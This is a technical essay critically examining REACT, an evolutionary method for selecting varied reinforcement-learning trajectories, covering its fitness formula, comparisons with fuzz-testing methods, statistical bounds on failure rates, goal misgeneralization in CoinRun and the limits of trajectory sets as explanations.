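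The default rates are 0.75 for crossover and 0.5 for mutation. Under the algorithm's formal definition, a population of ten therefore produces eight children (7.5 rounded up) and five mutants per generation. Including the initial ten, this makes 530 runs of the policy over 40 generations. Running the policy from all 81 starting cells would take less than a sixth as many runs, so the grid serves only to show how the search behaves.

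Altmann and colleagues chose the settings mostly by trial. Fitness rose throughout the 40 generations but only slightly in the last ten, which they took to mean that the search had settled. They also compared five combinations of crossover and mutation rates. Crossover mainly exploits starting states that have already scored well, while mutation explores new ones. They set both rates fairly high to keep the whole population varied. With little crossover and a lot of mutation, run lengths varied hardly more than those from random starts.

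Larger populations did no better than a population of ten, partly because weak newcomers survive more easily in them and slow the search. If a large population is kept but only its ten best runs are shown, newcomers have to differ from many more runs to get into the top ten, and the top ten stops changing early. Altmann and colleagues also wanted the set to include a few unremarkable runs alongside the most extreme ones.

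### Scoring a run

The fitness of a run has three ingredients. The first is local diversity, the share of all possible positions that the run visits:

D_l(τ) = |{s ∈ τ}| / |{s ∈ S}|

τ is the trajectory, S is the set of possible states, and the vertical bars count distinct members. A three-cell path on a 9-by-9 grid has a local diversity of 3/81, or 0.04. A run that wanders over half the grid has 0.5. Altmann and colleagues reason that a wandering run tells the viewer more about the policy than a direct one does, even if it earns less reward.

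Global diversity measures how far a run lies from the most similar other run in the set. It needs a distance between two trajectories of possibly different lengths. For each point p on one trajectory, the program finds the nearest point on the other:

d(p, T) = min over t ∈ T of ‖p − t‖

It does this for every point on both trajectories, U and V, and takes the average:

δ(U, V) = [ Σ_{p∈U} d(p, V) + Σ_{q∈V} d(q, U) ] / (|U| + |V|)

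This is called the one-way distance, although the version in REACT measures in both directions. Global diversity is the distance to the nearest other trajectory, divided by the largest distance between any two positions, ⌈S⌉:

D_g(τ, 𝒯) = (1 / ⌈S⌉) · min over t ∈ 𝒯, t ≠ τ, of δ(τ, t)

𝒯 is the set of trajectories recorded so far. An exact copy of an earlier run has a global diversity of zero.

The remaining ingredient is certainty, the average probability that the policy gave to the actions it took:

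C(τ) = (1 / |τ|) · Σ π(a | s)

A run of three steps with probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 has a certainty of 0.7.

The joint fitness adds global diversity to a second term, which treats local diversity and certainty as the two coordinates of a point and measures the straight-line distance to the nearest such point among the earlier runs:

F(τ, 𝒯) = D_g(τ, 𝒯) + min over t ∈ 𝒯 of ‖(D_l(τ), C(τ)) − (D_l(t), C(t))‖

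Suppose the program has recorded one run on the 9-by-9 grid, a straight path of three cells, and now scores a second. The new path is also three cells long and lies two rows directly below the first. Each of the six cells is 2 away from the nearest cell on the other path, so δ = 12/6 = 2. The largest distance on the grid, from corner to corner, is 8√2, or about 11.3, so the global diversity is 2/11.3 ≈ 0.18. Both paths have a local diversity of 3/81. If their certainties are 0.95 and 0.60, the second term is 0.35, and the fitness of the new run is 0.18 + 0.35 = 0.53.

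In this example, two-thirds of the score comes from certainty. Altmann and colleagues don't weight the terms because each component lies between 0 and 1, and they report that preliminary studies supported this choice. But components with the same range can still influence the score unequally. Direct paths on this grid visit at most 17 cells, so their local diversities can differ by only about 0.2, while their certainties can easily differ by more.

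### Whether the formula matches its purpose

The formula uses the distance between certainties, so a run can score well by being either more or less certain than earlier runs. The new run would also have scored 0.53 if its certainty had been 0.95 and the earlier run's 0.60. A confident run therefore gains fitness in a population of hesitant ones, although Altmann and colleagues write that they want runs with low certainty, because hesitant decisions are more varied and may end in failure. Local diversity also depends on distance, so a very short run can score well if the earlier ones were long.

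This may be a better rule than the one they describe. A set with a range of certainties lets the viewer compare confident and hesitant behaviour, while ten hesitant runs would make a competent policy look poor. A trained policy is also likely to be confident from most starting states, so the unusual runs will mostly be hesitant anyway. But the final ten are not necessarily the runs in which the policy was least certain, and low certainty does not necessarily indicate a fault. On an open grid, going up and going right are often equally short routes to the target, and a policy that divides its probability evenly between them has a certainty of 0.5 while taking a perfect route.

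The formula has a less obvious problem in how it combines its two terms. Each term is calculated separately using the most similar earlier run, and that run may differ between the two terms. Suppose the earlier run in the worked example is A, and another three-cell earlier run, B, is six rows away on the other side and has the same certainty as the new run.

| Earlier runs | Global diversity | Second term | Fitness of the new run |
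|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| B only | 0.53 | 0 | 0.53 |
| A and B | 0.18 | 0 | 0.18 |

The new run differs clearly from both A and B, but its fitness falls to 0.18 when both are among the earlier runs, because it is close to A in position and matches B in certainty. The fitness would stay at 0.53 if the program first added the two differences for each earlier run and then took the smallest total.

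The scores also depend on the order of evaluation, because the program compares each run only with earlier ones. For example, if three parallel paths in rows 0, 2 and 8 are equal in length and certainty, the run in row 2 scores 0.18 in the order 0, 2, 8 but 0.53 in the order 8, 2, 0. The first run has nothing to be compared with, so the formula gives it no value and the program has to assign one. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that runs from the start of the search have an advantage over later ones, which face more and stronger competition. The published algorithm scores only the new runs in each generation, so a run that survives from an earlier generation can keep a high score even after a very similar run is added.

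Rescoring all 23 candidates against one another in every generation would remove this advantage and take only 253 comparisons. But if two near-identical runs both showed a rare behaviour, each would make the other look redundant, and the program might discard both. Scoring in sequence prevents this, because the earlier of the two keeps its score. A safer remedy would be to discard the weakest run, rescore the rest, and repeat until ten remain.

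### What position leaves out

REACT measures the distance between trajectories using only the positions the agent visited. It ignores their order, so two runs along the same corridor in opposite directions have a distance of zero. It also deletes consecutive repeats of a position before comparing runs, so an agent that stays in a doorway for twenty steps looks the same as one that walks straight through.

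Runs with opposite outcomes can therefore look similar under REACT's measures. Suppose an agent starts in a cell beside the target and stands still until time runs out, for a return of −100. In another run, it starts diagonally next to that cell and steps onto the target, for a return of 49. The global diversity between the two runs is about 0.10, and their local diversities are almost equal. Unless their certainties differ, these measures give little reason to keep both runs.

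Two runs can also follow the same path for different reasons. A robot arm might move its gripper to a point because the target is there, or move it to the same point and miss a target somewhere else, so identical positions can show either a skill or an error. This matters less on the fixed grid, because the target never moves and a nearly deterministic policy usually does the same thing each time it reaches a given cell.

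Continuous tasks have no finite number of positions to divide by, so Altmann and colleagues calculate local diversity by dividing the number of distinct positions by the length of the run. But a moving arm hardly ever returns to exactly the same coordinates, so unless the program rounds them, nearly every position is distinct and the measure will be close to 1 for both direct and wandering runs. The search then depends mostly on certainty and global diversity.

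### Why reward is not part of the score

Altmann and colleagues leave return out of the fitness because training already optimises for reward and they are not looking for the policy's best runs. This also lets them use return afterwards as an independent check on whether the runs really differ. If the fitness included return, a wide range of returns in the final set would show only that the search had found what it was set up to find.

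On the open grid, however, the check is not fully independent. An agent that walks to the target without revisiting a cell visits n cells in n − 1 steps, so its return is 50 − (n − 1) = 51 − n and its local diversity is n/81. Each value determines the other, and a difference of 0.1 in local diversity means a difference of about eight points in return. A search that spreads out local diversity will therefore also spread out returns, at least among successful runs. The robot-arm task provides a better check because the arm loses a point for each step it spends away from the target, however many positions it passes through.

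Other researchers include reward on purpose. In *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) look for starting situations in which a policy fails in different ways. One of their two search methods is MAP-Elites, an evolutionary algorithm that maintains variety by dividing possible behaviours into the cells of a grid. For a simulated spacecraft, the axes are where the craft first touches the ground and how fast it is descending at that moment. When two runs fall in the same cell, the algorithm keeps the one with the lower return, which pushes the search towards failure.

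This suits a tester who wants a list of faults, but it would be a poor way to give a fair impression of a policy, because it would show only the worst example of each kind of behaviour. The chart has an advantage over REACT's distance because a researcher can choose axes that matter for the task. However, someone has to choose those axes, whereas REACT's distance uses position, which is available in any task where the agent moves through space.

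### Adding targets and layouts

Most of the REACT experiments vary only where the agent starts. For the robot arm, Altmann and colleagues also varied the target by adding bits for its coordinates, because it would otherwise have been random and the search could not have controlled it. Six coordinates of nine bits each make a 54-bit string, with about 1.8 × 10¹⁶ possible values. They raised the population to 30 and the number of generations to 1,000, which comes to about 38,000 runs if the crossover and mutation rates stayed the same.

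Varying the layout too would make the search space even larger. With 81 cells, there are 6,480 ways to place an agent and a target. If each of the other 79 cells can be open or contain a hole, each placement has 2⁷⁹ layouts, or about 6 × 10²³. A layout is simple to encode, with one bit per cell, but distance is harder to measure because the same position can be beside the target in one layout and behind a wall in another. Altmann and colleagues suggest the Levenshtein distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into another. Applied to actions, it would give "right, right, up" and "right, up, up" a distance of 1, wherever the two runs took place.

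Some layouts are also impossible to solve. REACT ignores starting states that produce no run, but an agent walled off from its target still produces one, and a viewer might blame the policy for failing. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) deals with the same problem by running a second, independently trained policy from each situation where the first fails, and counting the failure only if the second succeeds. This cautious check also discards solvable situations where both policies fail.

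Altmann and colleagues expect random sampling to scale poorly once targets and layouts vary, and they note that evolutionary methods have a reputation for covering large search spaces. This is plausible, but their 2024 comparison doesn't show whether they are right, because their random baseline is just the initial population before any evolution. On the grid, that gives the baseline ten runs, while REACT chooses its ten from 530. A fairer baseline would draw 530 random starts and select ten runs with the same fitness formula. The two baselines could give very different results. Kang and colleagues tested a simulated two-legged walker that falls from 1.6% of random starts. Ten random starts have about a 15% chance of including a fall, but 530 would include eight or nine falls on average, and a selection rule could pick them out.

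Mazouni and colleagues gave random testing the same budget as the search methods, 5,000 runs each. They used three tasks: landing the spacecraft, where two numbers describe the initial push; driving a taxi on an 18-by-13 map, where the positions of the taxi, passenger and destination vary; and walking over obstacles, where 15 values describe the course. MAP-Elites found between 7% and 14% more kinds of behaviour than random testing. Its advantage was largest for the spacecraft, whose starting situation takes the fewest values to describe, so the advantage evidently doesn't depend only on the number of values to search. The advantage was around 8% for the obstacle courses, of which there are about a billion.

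Their other method, Novelty Search, is closer to REACT because it ignores reward and looks only for runs unlike earlier ones. On the spacecraft task, it found up to 20% more kinds of behaviour than random testing, but it only matched random testing on the other two tasks. Its results also depended heavily on which measurements the researchers used to describe behaviour. For the walker, it found 90% more faults than random testing with one pair of measurements and about 20% fewer with another. REACT uses a different score and aims for a small set, so these figures don't apply to it directly. Still, they suggest that a search driven only by difference depends heavily on how distance is measured, which makes REACT's reliance on position more concerning.

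Kang and colleagues covered a wider range of sizes, with starting situations described by 2 values for Mountain Car, 15 for the walker and 66 for a driving simulator. They compared random testing with five methods of fuzz testing, which generates many inputs to try to make a system fail. Random testing was competitive on simple tasks, and guidance became more important as the tasks grew more complex. This supports the expectation of Altmann and colleagues, although it concerns the number of crashes found. MDPFuzz, the method that found crashes most effectively, found a limited variety of them.

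An alternative to both evolution and random sampling is to place each new starting situation in the emptiest part of the space, as Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) do in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*. If earlier tests had the values 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, the next test is at or near 1, which is 0.3 from its nearest neighbour, and the one after that is around 0.5. Finding the emptiest point exactly is very hard when each situation has many values, so the program sets them one at a time. The user can also direct it towards situations that are expected to be difficult, such as those with larger obstacles. Lin and colleagues report that their starting situations were more varied than random ones and cut testing effort by more than half.

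Their method can choose all its starting situations before running the policy, so it needs much less computation than REACT. But evenly spaced starts do not guarantee varied behaviour. An agent might reach the target from all four corners of a room and get stuck only when it starts in a small area near the middle. REACT compares the runs, so once it finds such an area, it favours keeping a run from there if that run differs from the others in position, local diversity or certainty.

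## What a chosen set of trajectories can establish

Suppose REACT finds a small area in the middle of a room where the agent gets stuck, and one of the ten runs in the final set shows this. A viewer could draw several conclusions from that run, some of which need much more evidence than others.

| Claim | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The policy can do X | The agent can get stuck in this room | One run, from a start that can occur |
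| It does X this often | It gets stuck from 2% of starts | Random runs from a stated distribution |
| It never does X | It never gets stuck near the door | Every possible case, or enough random runs to put a low limit on the rate |
| A viewer can predict it | The viewer can tell where it will get stuck | A test on situations the viewer has not seen |
| It pursues goal G or works by mechanism M | It gets stuck because it is heading for a wall and not for the target | Experiments in which rival accounts predict different results |

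### One run shows that something can happen

If the agent gets stuck in one run, it can get stuck, no matter how the researchers found that run. Their search may have discarded 520 others, but the policy still produced this one. A varied set of trajectories is therefore well suited to showing that a policy has a certain ability, or that it does not always succeed.

The simulator has to behave like the environment where people will use the agent, and the run has to begin in a situation that can arise there. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, list moving an agent to a new position as an example of a "fat-hand" intervention, one that unintentionally changes more than the researcher intended. Moving the agent is harmless on the open grid, where its position is the whole state. In Amidar, the state also includes the track that the player has already covered. If a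 researcher moves the player to the far corner of a fresh board, no covered track leads there, so ordinary play could not have produced the situation. A failure from that start might never occur in a real game.

A single run can also be a fluke if the policy samples its actions. This isn't always visible in REACT's certainty score, which averages the action probabilities. Suppose a run has twenty steps, and the policy gave its chosen action a probability of 0.99 at nineteen of them and 0.001 at the other. The certainty is 0.94, which looks high, but the probability of the whole run is the product of these probabilities, so the policy would follow this path only about once in 1,200 attempts from the same start. Viewers could spot such runs more easily if the lowest action probability were shown beside each one.

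### Estimating how often it happens

When a program chooses trajectories for variety, the set misrepresents how often each behaviour occurs. In the experiments by Kang and colleagues, a simulated walker fell in 1.6% of runs from random starts. A search for dissimilar runs might put three different falls in a set of ten, and a viewer who mistook the set for a typical sample would estimate the failure rate at 30%.

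Statisticians can correct for uneven sampling when they know how likely each item was to enter the sample. REACT provides no such probabilities, because whether a run stays in the set depends on which other runs the search found. RoCUS gives more weight to likely situations, but also to runs that show the behaviour under study, so its samples overstate how common that behaviour is.

To estimate how often a policy does something, researchers have to draw starting situations at random from a stated distribution and run the policy from each one. The estimate can depend heavily on the distribution. For example, an agent that gets stuck in the middle of a room may do so often if it starts in random cells, but never if it always enters by the door and follows the wall.

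*CORE-RL* (2026) describes a procedure of this kind. The tester runs the policy N times under chosen noise settings, counts the failures k, and computes an upper limit on the true failure rate. This limit is the failure rate at which the probability of k or fewer failures in N runs would be δ, where 1 − δ is the confidence level. The tester approves the policy only if the limit is below a threshold. For example, with 90% confidence and a 5% threshold, the policy passes after 45 runs with no failures, or after 77 runs with one. The result applies only to the noise settings tested.

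### What it takes to say "never"

Suppose that the agent doesn't get stuck in any of n random runs. If its true rate of getting stuck were p, the chance of seeing n runs without it would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive this formula for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend a simpler version to surgeons, called the rule of three, which puts the limit at about 3/n when there are more than 30 cases. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small.

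| Runs without the event | Exact 95% upper limit | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

A policy that completes ten runs without a failure could still fail a quarter of the time. Carter and Woolson warn against calling a treatment harmless based on so little data, and the same caution applies to an agent. Even after 300 runs without a failure, the policy could still fail 100 times in the next 10,000.

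The formula also gives an upper limit on how often a policy could succeed at a task it has failed in every sampled attempt. *REIN* (2026) applies it to language models that answer a question wrongly every time. After eight wrong answers, the model's true success rate could still be as high as 31%, and after 64, as high as 4.6%.

These limits hold only for independent random runs. They don't apply to the 530 runs of a REACT search, because the algorithm derives later starting states from earlier ones. Random runs from the starting state used in training give a valid limit, but only for behaviour from that state.

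A thorough search for failures that finds none provides some reassurance. How much depends on how often the search finds failures when they exist, which researchers could measure by planting known faults in a policy.

A set of trajectories can occasionally establish that a policy never does something. If the policy and the environment are both deterministic and there are few possible starts, as on the open grid, one run from each start covers every case.

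### Whether a viewer can predict the policy

A viewer may understand every trajectory in a set and still wrongly predict what the agent will do in a new situation. For example, someone who sees an agent get stuck in two corners on the left of a grid might conclude that it can't deal with corners, when its actual problem is with cells on the left. Both rules fit the set, and the viewer may feel equally confident about either. Researchers can test whether viewers have learned the right rule by showing them new situations, asking what the agent will do, and then running the policy to check their answers.

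Viewers' prediction scores need a baseline. If the agent reaches the target from 79 of 81 cells, a viewer who always predicts success will be right 97.5% of the time without seeing any runs. A fair test would compare people who saw a varied set of runs with people who saw ordinary runs, and would report their accuracy on the rare failures separately. The meaning of the score also depends on which new situations people are asked to predict. Random situations test how well people predict the agent in general, while situations near the edge of a known fault test whether they have understood the fault.

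A set of trajectories that covers many situations does not guarantee good predictions. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) makes a similar point about if-then rules that a program extracts from a policy. It distinguishes between a rule's confidence, how many situations the rules cover, how often they agree with the policy's actions, and the return they earn. In one experiment, the program kept only rules with a confidence of at least 0.90. So few rules remained that none applied to any decision in the test, and a fallback network made every choice. Similarly, a viewer can learn only rules that hold for the trajectories in the set but are too narrow to help predict behaviour in other situations.

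### The CoinRun agent and the moved coin

A policy's goal is even harder to identify. CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding obstacles and monsters. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels that always had the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agent learned to reach the coin reliably. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level.

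On the training levels, "get the coin" and "go right" lead to the same behaviour. We can express the problem with Bayes' rule, where τ is a trajectory:

P(coin | τ) / P(right | τ) = [P(τ | coin) / P(τ | right)] × [P(coin) / P(right)]

If both goals make a run equally probable, the first fraction on the right-hand side is 1 and the odds don't change, no matter how many such runs the viewer sees. When the coin is moved, the two goals lead to different behaviour. Suppose that an agent seeking the coin would run past it 5% of the time, and one that just goes right would do so 95% of the time. A single run past the coin then multiplies the odds in favour of "go right" by 19.

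A varied set might not have exposed this. If a program changed only the agent's starting position, it could find ten very different runs, all with the coin at the right-hand end. Runs can separate two goals only if they vary in something that the goals treat differently, so someone must first think of moving the coin, or at least let the search change its position.

Frequencies alone can also mislead. In *CoinRun* (2023), Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, but a simple program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%, because the coin was often in its path. The agent's percentage therefore doesn't show that it usually pursued the coin. Armstrong and colleagues think the difference may come from the trained agent being better at avoiding monsters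 and lava. In one of their recordings, the agent keeps jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin lies behind it, which is better evidence about its goal than the percentage is. Several of the researchers had a commercial interest in their own remedy for goal misgeneralization, but this comparison concerns the standard agent, and *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) also reports that an agent trained in the usual way typically ignores a coin in the middle of the level.

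The moved coin rules out "get the coin" as a description of what the agent does, but many other goals remain possible. To test whether the agent was heading for the wall, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that it could pass through. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going, which favours "go right" over "go to the wall". However, the agent always began on the left, so it might also be moving as far as possible from where it began. Starting it near the right-hand end would test that idea, but other explanations would remain untested.

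Langosco and colleagues also found that different parts of their agent's network had learned different things. The actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates future reward and guides the actor's training. The critic's estimates were highest just before the end wall, whether or not there was a coin, while the actor carried on through the wall. The researchers could see this only because they read the critic's output. The agent's movements show what the actor does but not how it works, since two actors that move identically could work differently inside.

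One can ask whether an agent's behaviour looks goal-directed at all before asking which goal it has. In a small grid, Langosco and colleagues compared the probability of a run under an agent seeking one of the squares with its probability under a policy with no goal. A run to the target's former location had a 99.99% probability of coming from a goal-seeking agent, compared with 7% for a policy that had memorised one route and moved at random elsewhere. This method requires a list of possible goals in advance, and the researchers acknowledge that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments.

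### Why complete knowledge of behaviour may not be enough

The problem persists even if we know what the policy does in every state. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour, and Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) identified the central difficulty that many reward functions can make the same policy optimal. In the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal.

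There are less trivial examples. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out exactly which changes to a reward function leave various kinds of behaviour the same. One well-known change is potential shaping, which assigns a number Φ(s) to each state and alters the reward for moving from s to s′:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

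For example, with γ = 1, the agent could gain 5 points on entering a certain room and lose 5 on leaving it. If ending a run inside the room also counts as leaving, the gains and losses cancel for every run that begins outside. In general, the extra terms add up to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the initial state. The agent can't change where it started, so the same actions remain best, and someone watching it could not tell whether it values the room.

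Trajectories tell us less about the reward than the full policy does. Skalse and colleagues show that if we observe only the states an optimal policy visits, the reward elsewhere can be almost anything, as long as it gives the agent no reason to leave its usual path. Generated trajectories can show what the policy does in some of the unvisited states, but they can't remove the ambiguity about the reward that remains when the whole policy is known.

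These proofs apply to optimal or systematically near-optimal policies and unlimited data. A trained network may be far from optimal and may not contain anything like a reward function, so it may not have a precisely defined goal. That makes it harder to infer a goal from ten runs.

In 2021, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch studied agents that balance reward against randomness in their actions. They found that observing such agents pursue the same reward in sufficiently different environments can overcome the ambiguity about what that reward is. Moving the coin applies the same idea. However, Skalse and colleagues warn that a reward function that fits behaviour perfectly in one environment may be useless for predicting behaviour in another with different dynamics.

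### Explanation or test

For some decisions, a person only needs to see what a policy does. Skalse and colleagues describe a similar idea for reward functions, which they call ambiguity tolerance. If the data leave several reward functions possible, the ambiguity doesn't matter as long as they all lead to the same result in the intended application. We can extend this idea to people. Someone who will use the CoinRun agent only on levels with the coin at the right-hand end doesn't need to know whether it seeks the coin. A warehouse manager who learns that a robot gets stuck in one corner can block off the corner without knowing why. The argument no longer holds when conditions change, because the rival explanations may then predict different behaviour.

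Others would say that such a set only suggests hypotheses. Atrey and colleagues argued this about saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most influence a network's output. They looked at 90 papers and found 46 claims that relied on these maps. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of an agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence. Some could not be tested, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

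Atrey and colleagues recommend stating which feature matters, what the agent has learned about it and what behaviour results, then changing that feature in the game. For example, saliency maps of the game Breakout highlight a gap in a wall of bricks, and people had taken this to mean that the agent aims at such gaps. The researchers moved the whole pattern of bricks sideways. If the explanation were right, the highlighting should have followed the gap with little change, but its strength depended heavily on where the gap was. In Amidar, the maps highlighted the score on the screen. When the researchers changed only the displayed number, the agent played worse, to varying degrees. This suggests that the network uses the displayed score, but doesn't show how. They concluded that saliency maps are useful for exploration but cannot explain behaviour on their own.

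The criticism applies only partly to trajectory sets. A saliency map is indirect evidence of what a network does, while a trajectory is the behaviour itself. A single trajectory can show that the agent got stuck in that run, but a further experiment is needed to confirm that it got stuck because it mistook a shadow for a wall. A good follow-up would state beforehand which result would count against the explanation, then remove the shadow and restart the agent from the same cell.

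Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, accept that representative trajectories provide valuable insights but object that these don't quantify the policy's properties. They instead extract logical rules and calculate, for instance, how closely the rules match what the agent does. They also think the field relies too much on user studies, whose results vary with the audience.

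REACT's scores describe the set of runs and do not give the policy's failure rate. A measure of how well rules fit a policy does not measure what a person learns from reading them, so claims about viewers still need to be tested with people. Veronese and colleagues point out that summaries built from few trajectories often come with no way to check how well they apply to new situations.

A varied set of trajectories can refute the claim that an agent always reaches its target, but it cannot show that the agent is reliable. It is not a full test, because it does not include a criterion for passing. I would call it an explanation only with respect to a particular decision, and otherwise a good source of questions.

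### Showing the varied set beside a random sample

Showing the viewer a random sample as well removes much of the confusion about frequency. Zhou and colleagues do a version of this in their pictures of the arena. They draw the paths they searched for in orange over ordinary paths in blue, so the viewer can see how unusual the orange paths are.

For runs that people watch as video, numbers can do the same job:

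1. Generate the varied set and describe each notable behaviour in terms that a computer can check, such as "the walker falls within 100 steps".
2. Draw a fresh random sample, say 300 starts from a stated distribution, and run the policy from each.
3. Count how many of these runs show each behaviour, and print the count and its upper limit beside the matching run in the varied set.
4. Show a few of the random runs as well, so that the viewer knows what ordinary behaviour looks like.

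For the walker that falls from 1.6% of starts, the random sample of 300 runs would contain about five falls. Each fall in the varied set would then carry the label "5 of 300 random runs, at most 3.5% with 95% confidence". If a behaviour appears in the varied set but in none of the 300 runs, its label would show that it can happen but probably does in fewer than 1% of cases.

Researchers have to describe the behaviour before they draw a new random sample. If they adjust the description after looking at the sample, they can make the behaviour seem rarer or more common than it is. The labels also depend on the distribution of starts, so a company that moves its robots to a different kind of building would have to count again. The extra 300 runs are easy to do in a simulator, and their results add only a line of text to each video, but it would take an experiment to show whether viewers use the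 numbers well.

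## Experiments scored by computer

Altmann and colleagues tested REACT on two grids and a simulated robot arm, and used a computer to measure how much the runs in each set differed. Tests like these can show whether the search finds more varied behaviour than simpler methods. Whether that variety would help a person is a separate question, which computer tests can also partly answer.

### Ten searches, one policy

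FlatGrid, the open grid, is the easiest of the three tasks. HoleyGrid is the same size but contains holes, and falling into one ends the run with a penalty of 50 points. Altmann and colleagues trained a policy on a single layout of holes for 150,000 steps, stopping once the policy had just begun to succeed. From its usual start, it reached the target in 14 steps, for a return of 36.

In the third task, FetchReach, a robot arm has to move its gripper to a target point. Every run lasts 50 steps, and the arm loses a point for each step in which the gripper is more than 0.05 units from the target, so the best possible returns are close to 0. During training, the gripper always started in the centre, and the target appeared at random places around it. The researchers compared policies from several stages of training.

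The repeated searches used ten random seeds but always the same trained policy. They show that REACT gives similar results across runs on that policy, but not that the results would hold for another policy trained in the same way, which might have different faults. The ten searches on FlatGrid therefore count as one case when making a claim about policies in general.

### How the score works

In 2024, the researchers compared sets mainly with box plots of returns and run lengths, and treated a wider range as a sign of more varied behaviour. In 2025, they reduced the returns to a single score, which they called fidelity. "Return-spread fidelity" is a clearer name, because fidelity usually means something else in this field.

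The score depends on how far each run's return lies from an average for the set, and longer runs count for more. If we average over trajectories, the printed formula comes to

F(𝒯) = Σ |τ| · |G(τ) − m| / Σ |τ|

Here G(τ) is the return of a run, |τ| is its length, and m is the average size of the returns, ignoring minus signs. Suppose a set contains two successful runs and one that ends in a hole:

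| Return | Length | Distance from m | Distance × length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 1.3 | 13.3 |
| 34 | 16 | 7.3 | 117.3 |
| −50 | 4 | 91.3 | 365.3 |

The average size m is (40 + 34 + 50)/3, or about 41.3. The products in the last column add up to 496 and the lengths to 30, so the score is about 16.5.

A single run with a positive return always scores 0, because its return is the average. For example, the 16-step walk across the open grid has a return of 34, so m is also 34 and the distance between them is 0. Ten identical copies of the walk also score 0. The training-start baseline therefore had to score 0 on the grids, regardless of how much a viewer might learn from it.

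Negative returns cause a different problem. A single run with a return of −50 scores 100, since m is 50 and the run lies 100 points below it. Ten identical failures would also score 100, although the viewer would see the same behaviour each time. On the robot arm, where no return is above zero, the printed formula would give high scores to sets with large penalties even if the returns hardly differed. An ordinary average, which keeps the minus signs, would avoid this. In the example, the average would be 8 and the score about 32, and any set of identical runs would score 0.

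Weighting by length can hide the behaviour a viewer most needs to see. Because REACT drops consecutive repeats of a position, an agent that stands still until time runs out has a run of length 1. Suppose such a run, with a return of −100, is added to the two successful runs in the table. The set then scores about 27 if the score uses the shortened length, but about 130 if it uses the full 100 steps.

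Altmann and colleagues report scores between 0 and a little over 2 for the grids, which is too low to have been calculated from raw returns. Even if an agent walks straight to a corner target from random starting cells, its returns differ from their average by about three points. The researchers presumably rescaled the returns in a way the printed formula leaves out. We can therefore compare methods on the same task, but the absolute values mean little.

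### Results on the grids

The 2025 study gives these approximate scores:

| Runs in the set | FlatGrid | HoleyGrid |
|---|---|---|
| Training start | 0 | 0 |
| Random starts | 0.35 | 1.5 |
| Starts from a search that maximises the score itself | 0.25 | Under 0.3 |
| Starts from REACT | 0.75 | Above 2 |

REACT has the highest score on both grids. It scores about twice as much as random starts on FlatGrid and at least a third more on HoleyGrid. Altmann and colleagues make a larger claim in the abstract of the 2024 conference paper, where they report "up to 400% increased fidelities". That increase can't be relative to the training start, which scores zero, because a percentage gain over zero is undefined. In the 2025 figures, gains of several hundred per cent appear only against the search that maximises the score, which does worse than picking cells at random on both grids.

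The plots from 2024 help explain the scores. On FlatGrid, random starts mostly gave high returns, because many put the agent closer to the target than its usual start did. REACT's runs covered a wider range of returns more evenly, and some failed. On HoleyGrid, REACT's advantage was slight, though its set included runs with returns a little below −50, in which the agent fell into a hole after a few steps.

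The same plots showed a narrower range of returns on HoleyGrid than on FlatGrid, yet random starts later scored four times as high on HoleyGrid. The rescaling or the treatment of failures may explain this. Either way, a higher score on one task than on another doesn't show that the agent's behaviour is more varied there.

Altmann and colleagues argued that the HoleyGrid policy could be described as robust with high certainty because the middle half of the returns in REACT's set was above zero. This treats a set chosen for variety as if it were a random sample. The inference has some value, since a search for unusual runs tends to include more failures than a random sample would. But up to a quarter of the runs could have failed without changing the conclusion, and nobody had counted how many starting cells lead to a hole.

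### The robot arm at different stages of training

In the 2024 experiment, the researchers compared three policies for the robot arm, trained for 100,000, 3 million and 5 million steps. From the usual start, the average returns were about −1.8, −1.7 and −1.6, so under each policy the arm spent, on average, fewer than two of its 50 steps away from the target. The distance the gripper travelled differed much more, falling from 0.73 for the least trained policy to 0.12 and then 0.11, although the target was never more than 0.3 away. Someone comparing the policies on these figures alone would reject the least trained one for its wasted movement.

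Random starting states revealed no useful difference in returns between the three policies. In REACT's sets, the returns varied more and their median fell as training went on. Altmann and colleagues thought overfitting was the most likely explanation, meaning that the longer-trained policies had become too specialised to their training situations. This is plausible, because the gripper always started in the same place during training and REACT moved it elsewhere.

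However, REACT searched separately for each policy, so the three sets began from different states. The returns could vary more for the longest-trained policy because it had become more specialised, or because the search happened to find harder starting states for it. A simple check would be to pool the 30 starting states from each set and run every policy from all 90, which would take 270 runs. If the longest-trained policy still had the most variable returns, the search could not be the reason.

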